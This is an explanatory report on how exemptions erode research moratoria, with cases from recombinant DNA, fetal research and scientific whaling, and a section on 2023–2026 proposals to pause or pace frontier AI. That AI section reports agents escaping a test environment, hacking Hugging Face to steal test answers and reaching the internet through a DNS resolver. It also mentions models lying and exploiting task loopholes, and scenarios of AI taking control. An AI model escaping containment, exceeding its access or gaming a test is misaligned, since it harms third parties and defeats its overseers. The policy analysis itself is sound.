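# How exemptions weaken research moratoria, and what this means for pausing frontier AI

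## What a research moratorium is and how it can lose force

A research moratorium suspends a line of research for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. Scientists, funders and governments have used moratoria when a technology seemed to be advancing faster than anyone could judge its risks. In the best-known case, a committee of biologists in 1974 asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced from different organisms, until they understood the hazards better. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have called for similar restraint on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them.

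Some moratoria hold, but others erode, meaning that they restrain less in practice while formally staying in force. Whalers kept killing whales under permits for scientific research, and virologists and officials disputed which experiments a US funding pause on risky virus research covered. Erosion is harder to see than a plain violation, such as when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 although his country's regulations forbade the work. Whether a pause on frontier AI would erode depends a good deal on how it is written, so this section first describes what a moratorium consists of.

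### Moratoria, bans and pauses

The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where it meant a delay in paying a debt, granted by imperial edict. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, a review of twelve past cases, Herzog and Parson (2016) define the modern sense as "a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity". They place it midway between consent and prohibition because the activity may later resume freely, resume under controls or end for good.

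A moratorium is temporary, whereas a ban is presumed to be permanent. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a survey for the research organisation RAND, takes this distinction from a 2022 review by Valerie Bonham, who also sorts moratoria by whether a legislature, another arm of government or the scientists themselves impose them. In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) consider a moratorium with no term and no trigger for ending it a contradiction. Cook-Deegan found in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, that politicians sometimes used "moratorium" to mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

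In a voluntary pause, people in a field agree to stop. The pause binds only those who agree, and they have little except disapproval to enforce it. Cook-Deegan knew of no violation during the voluntary phase of the recombinant DNA pause, but there were no inspectors, which weakens this as evidence that disapproval was enough. In a funding pause, a funder stops paying for the research, which binds only those who take its money. A legislature or regulator can impose a legal moratorium on everyone in its territory, including private companies. States can also agree by treaty to suspend an activity, but Kaan and colleagues point out that most treaties let members leave, and that in many countries a treaty has no force at home until the legislature passes its own law.

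Withholding public money does least to stop research where private money is plentiful. From 1980 the US government in effect refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, but private centres continued it using clinical fees and donations. In 1988 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the refusal had removed the government's most direct means of influencing the field, and Cook-Deegan adds that officials could no longer even monitor it. Private companies also lead the development of AI, so a pause on public grants alone would affect little of it.

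### The parts of a moratorium

Herzog and Parson count only three basic parts of a moratorium: its scope, the people who adopt it and those it binds, and the conditions for ending it. They treat anything further, such as a review process, as a separate commitment. A longer list is more useful for studying erosion, since a moratorium can lose force through parts that the short list leaves out. This list has seven parts: the forbidden act, the people covered, the exemptions, the body that decides doubtful cases, the means of verification, the penalty, and the condition for ending.

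An exemption is a provision that permits some activity the moratorium would otherwise forbid. It can be a necessary part of the design rather than a drafting mistake or a favour to a lobby. Herzog and Parson classify moratoria by purpose: some manage an uncertain risk, some are a partial victory for people who think an activity is wrong in itself, and some keep rivals from provocative acts while they negotiate. A moratorium meant to manage risk has to allow studies that measure the risk and develop controls, because without them there would never be good grounds for ending it. People who object to the activity on principle don't need those studies and want the moratorium to be as broad as they can get.

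A purpose exemption allows research based on why someone is doing it. The US Congress wrote one in 1974, when it suspended research on living fetuses before or after an induced abortion unless the research was "for the purpose of assuring the survival of such fetus". The alternative is a measurable limit, such as a maximum size for experiments. Herzog and Parson found both approaches among eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering (deliberate, large-scale changes to the climate), and the proposals that relied on purpose gave little guidance on how to apply it. An inspector can measure how much reflective mist a team sprayed into the upper atmosphere, but has to rely mostly on the team's word for why, because teams with different purposes may use the same equipment and get the same results. However, small experiments reveal only part of what a large one would do, so a measurable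 limit has to change as knowledge grows, and each change could loosen it too far.

Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping to the rules. The early recombinant DNA guidelines provided little of it. In early 1977, two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco cloned rat genes using a carrier molecule that a federal committee had approved, but the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not yet given it the certification the guidelines required. According to Cook-Deegan, this began as a misunderstanding, since news of such decisions often spread by telephone, and one of the researchers, Axel Ullrich, destroyed his bacteria that March after his laboratory chief talked to an NIH deputy director. A reporter at *Science* made the incident public at the end of September.

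*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on preserving governments' ability to restrain AI, proposes a regime with several of these parts. It would forbid training runs above set thresholds of compute, the computing power used to train, test or run AI models. Verification would rely on moving large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and tracking chip production so that new chips went only there. Developers could keep running existing models, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that broad restrictions prevent the benefits of further development as well as the risks, which is why most such proposals plan for the restrictions to end.

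An invented case shows how the parts of a moratorium can fail separately. A government announces that publicly funded laboratories may not do experiment X, except for safety purposes. The ban lasts three years or until an expert panel reports on the risks, whichever comes first. A review board rules on doubtful cases, each laboratory files a yearly report, and offenders lose their grants. Before the ban, one laboratory ran X forty times a year.

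| Part | How it fails while the others hold |
|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A new method produces the same result by steps outside the written definition of X. |
| People covered | The laboratory's staff run X at a private company that takes no public money. |
| Exemption | The laboratory adds a safety measurement to each of its forty runs, and the wording obliges the board to let them through. |
| Deciding body | The board's members all come from laboratories that do X, and they approve requests that the wording does not cover. |
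| Verification | The yearly reports list project titles, and nobody visits. |
| Penalty | An inspector finds a forbidden run, and the funder sends a stern letter because the laboratory is its best. |
| Ending condition | Three years pass before the panel has met, and X resumes with nothing learned. |

Cook-Deegan's history includes real examples of several of these failures. A US review committee controlled heritable changes to human DNA through its authority over recombinant DNA. In 1995 scientists proposed to prevent diseases of the mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry their own genes, by moving the nucleus of a patient's egg into a donor's egg. Any daughter would pass the change on to her children, but the method spliced no genes, so it fell outside the committee's review.

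A moratorium can also become stricter than anyone decided when a body it depends on stops working. Federal money for research on in vitro fertilisation required review by an Ethics Advisory Board. In 1980 the board lost its budget to another commission and closed, but the regulations still required its review. No one could approve projects, so case-by-case review became a ban that no legislature had voted for. In 1985 Congress suspended fetal research pending advice from a new bioethics committee. The committee lost its funding in 1989 without having issued a report, and the suspension lasted until 1993.

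### Telling erosion from breach, withdrawal and revision

Activity under a moratorium can rise through open breach, lawful withdrawal or revision, none of which is erosion. In an open breach, someone does what the text forbids. In a lawful withdrawal, a party uses its right to leave and says so. In a revision, whoever has the authority changes the text because of new information about the risk, whereas erosion leaves the text unchanged.

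We can tell them apart by comparing the amount of the restrained activity before and after, and asking who approved the change and on what evidence. Suppose the laboratory in the example drops from forty runs a year to four in the first year, then climbs back to thirty-six by the third. If nobody approved the extra runs and the text forbids them, the laboratory has broken the rule. If it gave up its grants and announced that the rule no longer applied to it, it has withdrawn. If the panel published new measurements showing that most versions of X are harmless, and the government took those versions off the list, the government has revised the rule. But if the laboratory's own safety officer approved thirty-six runs as safety work, with the paperwork in order but no new evidence about the risk, the moratorium has eroded.

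The questions about approval and evidence matter most in judging whether a moratorium has lost force. The pause on recombinant DNA research gave way to published guidelines after an international conference at Asilomar in California, and these matched kinds of experiment to levels of laboratory containment. The research flourished after 1975, but a count of experiments alone would wrongly suggest that restraint had collapsed. A fair objection is that many of the people who approved the change wanted to do the work. Later experience partly answers this, since Herzog and Parson describe the first guidelines as conservative, and relaxing them later led to no mishaps. Martin Cline's case is simpler. In July 1980 Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, in violation of the guidelines and of the rules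 protecting human subjects. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

The count should include work that has moved to people or countries outside the rule's reach, since Kaan and colleagues warn that researchers may leave for places with laxer oversight. What to count also depends on what the moratorium was meant to do. When US lawmakers cut off federal money for research on embryos, they knew that private research would continue. The rule mostly kept public money out of such research, though it would have failed from the start if the aim had been to stop the research altogether. When an activity is growing fast, as frontier AI is, a count that stays flat may be far below what it would have been without a moratorium.

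### What past cases can hide

The past moratoria we can learn from are a skewed sample. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technological restraint, Matthijs Maas argues that people remember new weapons and failed arms control better than technologies that nobody built. When a state drops a project because of its risks or a treaty, later observers also tend to assume that the technology would never have worked. The way researchers select cases can add to the skew. Herzog and Parson included only moratoria that had attracted significant debate and an adequate literature, so one that everybody obeyed quietly would be unlikely to qualify.

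Maas thinks this leads to too much pessimism. He may be right, but concealed violations have the opposite effect, because a moratorium that someone broke in secret is counted as a success. For both reasons, the cases are better evidence of how moratoria can fail than of how often they fail.

It is also impossible to observe what would have happened without a moratorium, or with one where none existed. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), which models a technology that people learn about both by using it and by waiting, judges that the 2023 open letter's call for a pause on "giant AI experiments" was premature. Its reasons are that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that continued scaling had taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers. That judgement may be right, but the evidence comes only from what happened when developers carried on. The comparison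 therefore leaves out what researchers would have learned during a pause and whether it would have made later systems safer.

### What the surveys conclude for AI

Within those limits, Maas finds more restraint than most people expect. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Maas is still cautious about AI, because past restraint was easier where development was slow with nothing profitable along the way, where one institution controlled the work, or where the public disliked the technology, and AI has these features weakly or not at all. Many of his cases also involve one government dropping its own project, and a government that controls the work has little need for exemptions or inspectors. These cases are evidence about whether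 restraint is possible, but much weaker evidence about whether a shared rule survives its own exceptions.

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and is more sceptical of a pause. He writes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without consensus on which risks it must address, and notes that even many signatories of the 2023 letter ignored it. That judgement reflects opinion in 2024, and he allows that an incident that made catastrophic risk plain to the public might change the outcome. His finding that governments control physical things far better than knowledge or software depends less on current opinion. US export controls on encryption, for example, probably slowed its spread, but determined users got it anyway. He thinks elements of nuclear governance could carry over to AI if dangerous systems continue to need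 scarce, specialised hardware, but controls on hardware may not work if ordinary computers become powerful enough.

Nuclear history also offers a warning about freezes that favor one side. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how scholars interpret the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Most draw cautionary lessons, including that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. The review also finds some encouragement in the fact that, for a short time after the war, great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race and influential people considered giving up their country's monopoly.

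## Proposals to pause or slow frontier AI since 2023

In 2023, campaigners asked AI companies for a six-month pause. By late 2026, the proposals had split into two camps, one calling for a worldwide halt that might last decades and the other for a slower pace without a halt. The proposals also apply to different stages of developing a frontier model.

### How companies make a frontier model

In the first stage, pretraining, engineers run huge amounts of text, code and images through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network repeatedly predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which makes it harder to hide than the other stages.

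Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but little skill at long tasks. Companies add that skill in later training, much of which is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, a grader scores the result, and software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model has to run to make these attempts, and engineers call running a model "inference", whether it serves a customer or a researcher. A company that halts all inference on a model therefore also halts that model's reinforcement learning.

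Researchers run many small experiments to find better algorithms and training data, which can make models more capable without more compute. Companies also use finished models in their own research. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If models come to design and train their own successors, each generation could speed up development of the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The 2023 letter did not address this internal use of models, which is the main worry behind the 2026 proposals.

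### From a six-month pause to a worldwide halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on "giant AI experiments". Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Work on existing systems could continue, and the signatories hoped more of it would focus on accuracy and safety. No leading lab stopped. The letter did not explain how to tell, before training a system, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4.

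The same institute published a much shorter statement in October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would have no fixed end date and would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement left open which training runs or experiments count as developing superintelligence, and who would decide.

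Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) filled in those details with a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The agreement would prohibit training runs above a compute ceiling, set below the compute used for some models already on the market. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using current AI systems, and developers could train small models freely and mid-sized ones with approval.

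The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its governing council. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join for security and access to AI infrastructure. The coalition would impose sanctions on holdouts and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues insist that the halt be worldwide because they think a narrower one would gain little time. A pause by the United States alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint US–Chinese pause perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The worldwide halt would continue for "potentially decades", until researchers had solved the critical safety problems.

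Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They accept that the political will does not exist, and offer a staged version that governments could build up gradually.

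### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. These agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

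The statement is not binding and would not stop any AI development. Its signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They want the option of slowing down later, with an outside party to confirm that everyone else is slowing too. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Rival companies can more easily sign a statement that involves no immediate sacrifice, so the long list of names is better evidence of shared worry than of willingness to stop.

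The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, turned the request into specific rules within about a week. It had already published an international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, starting with the simplest, that the US government could impose on American companies alone.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
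|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their compute to serve customers, or leave it idle | They could generate training data for later, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run |
| Compute shares | Reserve, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | It slows progress most at lower capability levels, where the group thinks slowing matters less |
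| Older models only | Use in AI research only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine | Auditors have to decide which activities count as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Stay below a maximum level of risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | It rests on assessors' judgement, which companies would try to sway and a hostile government could abuse |

The group would move down the list over time but choose only one of the two middle options. Its ideal is the risk ceiling, which is also the hardest to run, because a company could go faster when it had good evidence of safety and would have to act when it caught a model misbehaving. Everyone in the group agrees on pacing aggressively once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, but they disagree about doing so now. Members' median forecasts for when companies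 will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030. They expect American restraint to gain at most a year or so without China, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. Only the first step was binding immediately, and only on Anthropic. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development drastically since about that summer, and because a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage within six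 to twelve months.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed American legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment. The wait restricts only this internal use of a new model, so the company can keep training and selling models in the meantime.

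OpenAI took a similar position in less detail. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backed pacing through joint action by labs and governments, and promised concrete proposals soon. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want labs to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The proposal therefore sets conditions for continuing development, and a company would have to stop only if it failed to meet one.

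As of early December 2026, none of these proposals was US law or part of a treaty. Amodei described the November framework as an early outline, and noted that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. The United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help them build trust but does not require either government to restrain its own developers.

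### What companies have paused

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the scope of the first stop. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company halted inference by frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The post does not mention a halt to pretraining.

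OpenAI had already pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" risk tier of its safety policy, until it could build better controls, Nolan reports. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that tier for cyberattacks. It continued training and evaluations that met stricter security rules but delayed a significant number of other tasks. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September the model was on the market and Altman had discussed at a staff meeting a voluntary pause with rival labs. The August measures can be read as the promised pause, since OpenAI did build better controls, but the company alone judged when those controls were good enough.

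On 20 September, an agent in training that was not supposed to have internet access sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI paused again, this time more broadly. The pause covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee wrote that "all inference" for those models had stopped. ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept running, so customers noticed nothing, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 千龙网.

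OpenAI said it would end the second pause once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out more simulated attacks on its own system. During the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Training restarted on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and frontier training now runs without live internet access. Both pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work at short notice, which some sceptics doubted. But the main part of each pause lasted about two weeks or less, and the aim was to repair security so that training could resume, which is much less than any advocate of a halt has in mind.

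In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic made a more general promise to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their capabilities. The third version, which replaced it in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued mainly that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Because it changed the text openly, Anthropic withdrew the promise rather than eroding it. It did so because of competition, which the promise was supposed to withstand, and not because it had found the risk to be lower than it thought in 2023.

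In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers around the world pause together. According to Axios, no other frontier lab had explicitly done so before. Amodei still writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is weaker than the 2023 commitment because it depends on what the company's leaders believe and sets no test that an outsider could apply.

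The US government has interfered with the release of models more than with their training. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reports. Neither measure stopped the companies from building their next models.

### The case for halting, pacing or carrying on

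Supporters of a halt first argue that nobody understands these systems well. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and Scher and colleagues note that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a particular goal. Current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. Developers can correct such failures afterwards in a weak model, but they might not be able to in a superintelligent one. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against far smaller risks. People who put the chance much lower, or who expect safety methods to improve along with the models, have less reason to accept a halt lasting decades.

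Supporters of pacing think extra time is most useful now, while training continues. Amodei writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when studying the dangers of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument answers the 2023 letter well but MIRI less well, because MIRI's draft would leave current models running and researchers could study them during a halt too. Amodei's case against stopping therefore also depends on the claims in his second essay that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe.

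It is very uncertain how much a slowdown would improve safety. In an example from AI Futures Project, a full-speed race carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control, and a well-run risk ceiling cuts this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group chose these numbers to illustrate its method and is unsure of them. If they are roughly right, pacing within one country would greatly reduce the risk but still leave a danger few people would accept, which strengthens the argument for an international halt.

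Some critics want the companies to stop without waiting for each other. One is the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had compared the September plan to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon when the driver ought to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from losing control, a 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

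Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in its defence. If competitors carry on, one company's stop may gain little time, so the case for SURA is much stronger if the stop would raise enough awareness to move governments or other labs to act.

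Opponents of any slowdown argue that it would hurt the economy and help China. Roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, by Axios' account, and a record third of American wealth is in those shares. American labs and policymakers also fear that if the US slowed down alone, it would lose its lead to China, where developers of models that anyone can download are catching up. The economic risk makes a pause hard to adopt and is some reason not to have one, but it does not bear on whether the technology is safe. The objection about China is more serious because, if it is right, a pause might change who builds dangerous AI without making it less likely to be built.

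AI Futures Project replies that China's progress depends partly on America's, because Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms that Americans discovered. The group puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, because there would be less to copy. It adds that American companies cannot yet keep a determined state from stealing their models, so if they race ahead, China might get the most powerful ones almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up in six months if the United States halted. Neither estimate is based on a test. If the lower one is right, the United States has little time to slow down on its own before China catches up.

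A halt could also create risks when it ends. During a long international agreement, chips that companies no longer use for research might accumulate, and if the agreement collapsed, its former members could use all of them for AI development at once. Because of this risk, AI Futures Project's international plan includes an arrangement for the parties to destroy each other's compute if the deal fails.

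## Whaling under scientific permits

The best-known purpose exemption in an international agreement is in the whaling convention of 1946, which lets governments license their citizens to kill whales for research. Since 1986 the agreed limit on commercial catches has been zero. Yet from 1987 to 2019 Japanese whalers killed 17,637 whales under research permits, according to the catch records of the International Whaling Commission, which the convention set up. The wording of the zero limit and the exemption did not change during that period.

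### What Article VIII allows

The governments that met in Washington in 1946 wanted whaling to continue. Whalers had exhausted one species after another, and the preamble to the governments' convention gives the aim as conserving whale stocks to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Each member of the International Whaling Commission has one vote, and a three-quarters majority can change the Schedule, an annex that sets protected species, seasons and catch limits.

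Article VIII of the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (text from the Centre for International Law) lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever number and on whatever conditions that government "thinks fit". The rest of the convention does not apply to whales killed this way, so a permit can cover a protected species, a closed season or a sanctuary. The government must report each permit at once. As far as practicable, it must also pass on the scientific results at least once a year and have the carcasses processed. It decides what happens to the proceeds.

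A government that wants to catch whales therefore also decides what counts as research. The article sets no maximum catch and does not require anyone to show that the research depends on killing whales.

The drafters took the clause almost unchanged from a whaling agreement of 1937. The rules at the time protected right whales, gray whales, undersized animals and mothers with calves, so biologists needed an exemption to examine one. Most of what scientists knew about how whales age, breed and feed came from carcasses on the decks of factory ships. The processing requirement stopped good meat and oil from going to waste. Lars Walløe, a Norwegian scientist who testified for Japan in 2013, said that Birger Bergersen, one of the drafters, had in mind fewer than ten whales for a country's research, but the drafters did not write that number into the article.

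For decades the exemption for scientific permits hardly mattered, because anyone who wanted whale meat could hunt under a commercial quota. According to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, Japan took 840 whales under special permits in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year. In the 32 years after its commercial hunt ended, Japan took an average of about 550 a year under such permits.

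### The 1982 vote and Japan's objection

Commercial whalers killed more than 72,000 whales a year in the 1960s and about 2.9 million over the twentieth century, according to Hovden's 2023 law article *International Whaling*. The International Whaling Commission's early quotas were too high and came down too slowly. In July 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season in the Antarctic and the 1986 season elsewhere. It also promised to complete a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks by 1990 and then consider other limits. The moratorium had no end date, so it would stay in force unless another three-quarters vote lifted it.

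Article V of the convention also lets a government opt out of a change to the Schedule by objecting within a set period. The change does not bind that government unless it withdraws the objection. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, though Peru soon withdrew its objection.

The United States could put pressure on Japan because American law allowed the government to cut the fishing rights of any country whose whalers undermined the commission, and Japan's catch off Alaska was worth far more than its whales. In 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would give up commercial whaling by 1988 and the United States would not impose the sanctions. Japan withdrew its objection in stages from 1987. Its last commercial hunts, in the Antarctic in 1986/87 and off its own coast in 1987, killed 2,750 whales.

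Japan announced almost at once that it would send its fleet back to the Antarctic under Article VIII. In 1988 President Reagan responded by barring Japan from fishing in US waters. By then American boats had taken over most of the fishing there, so the penalty cost Japan little.

### Japan's research programmes

Japan first proposed to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. After criticism, it began with a smaller feasibility study, killing 273 minkes in the 1987/88 season. It expanded this into JARPA, the Japanese Whale Research Program under Special Permit in the Antarctic, and then into the larger JARPA II. In 1994 Japan began a separate series of programmes in the North Pacific, killing 21 minkes at first and later adding other species.

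| Programme | Seasons | Planned catch per year | Whales killed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA | 1987/88 to 2004/05 | 300 minke, rising to 400 in 1995/96 | 6,816 minke |
| JARPA II | 2005/06 to 2013/14 | 850 minke, 50 fin, 50 humpback | 3,893 minke, 18 fin, no humpback |
| Later Antarctic programme | 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 333 minke | 1,337 minke |
| North Pacific programmes | 1994 to 2019 | 100 minke at first; by 2005, 220 minke, 100 sei, 50 Bryde's and 10 sperm | 3,155 minke, 1,628 sei, 734 Bryde's, 56 sperm |

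The plans for JARPA and JARPA II allowed the minke whale catch to vary by 10% either side of the target. In each of four seasons between 1989 and 1995, the fleet killed exactly 330 whales, the most the plan allowed. When the target rose to 400, it killed exactly 440 in each of the next two seasons. A fleet that stops so often at the upper limit looks as though it is filling a quota, although a larger sample does give better statistics.

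Over nine seasons, Japan's JARPA II programme killed about half the minke whales it had planned. It met its target only in the first season, when it took 856, and by 2012/13 the catch was down to 103. A fire on the factory ship cut short the second season, ships of the activist group Sea Shepherd obstructed several later ones, and demand for the meat was weak. Japan also postponed its planned humpback catch after international protests and never carried it out. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the JARPA II permits fell outside Article VIII of the whaling convention, and Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic for one season before starting a smaller programme.

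The Institute of Cetacean Research, set up in 1987 to run the programmes, chartered ships from Kyodo Senpaku, sold the whale meat to wholesalers and put the money towards the next expedition. Government subsidies covered the rest. Japan correctly argued that Article VIII required it to process the whales, and added that selling the meat avoided waste. But relying on these sales made the research budget depend on the number of whales killed, so switching to non-lethal methods would have deprived a programme of most of its income, even if they produced the same information. As demand for the meat fell, public money replaced sales revenue. In 2011 the government gave the programme about ¥2.3 billion from its budget for recovery from that year's tsunami.

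### How Iceland, South Korea and Norway kept whaling

Iceland did not object to the 1982 vote, so the zero limit bound it. From 1986 to 1989 it issued research permits under which whalers killed 292 fin whales and 70 sei whales. A resolution the commission adopted by consensus in 1986 called for using the products mainly at home. But most of them went to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by several campaign groups. Iceland stopped in 1990 and left the commission in 1992.

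Iceland rejoined the International Whaling Commission ten years after leaving, with a reservation to the moratorium whose validity some members dispute. Its whalers killed 200 minke whales under research permits between 2003 and 2007. From 2006 to 2022, they killed 1,454 whales commercially under the reservation, including 1,000 fin whales.

South Korea used Article VIII in only one season, 1986, when it killed 69 minke whales. It announced a new research hunt in 2012 but dropped the plan within months after protests at home and abroad. Article VIII would have allowed the hunt, so political opposition must have stopped it.

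Norway kept its objection to the moratorium. It paused commercial whaling after 1987, killed 289 minkes under research permits between 1988 and 1994, and resumed the commercial hunt in 1993. By 2022 Norwegian whalers had killed another 15,375 minkes under the objection, not far short of Japan's total under permits. Norway sets its own quotas and does not claim that the commercial hunt is research. This is not erosion as defined earlier, because Norway never accepted the restraint and its refusal was public from the start. Japan accepted the zero limit, and its whaling then grew again under permits while the limit still formally bound it.

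### Scientific review without a veto

Since 1979 the Schedule has required governments to submit proposed permits to the commission's Scientific Committee before issuing them. The committee, made up mostly of member governments' nominees, examines the aims, the methods, the number of whales and the likely effect on the stock. It can criticise a proposal but not refuse it. The commission can pass a resolution asking a government to withdraw a permit, and it passed many, but these are only recommendations.

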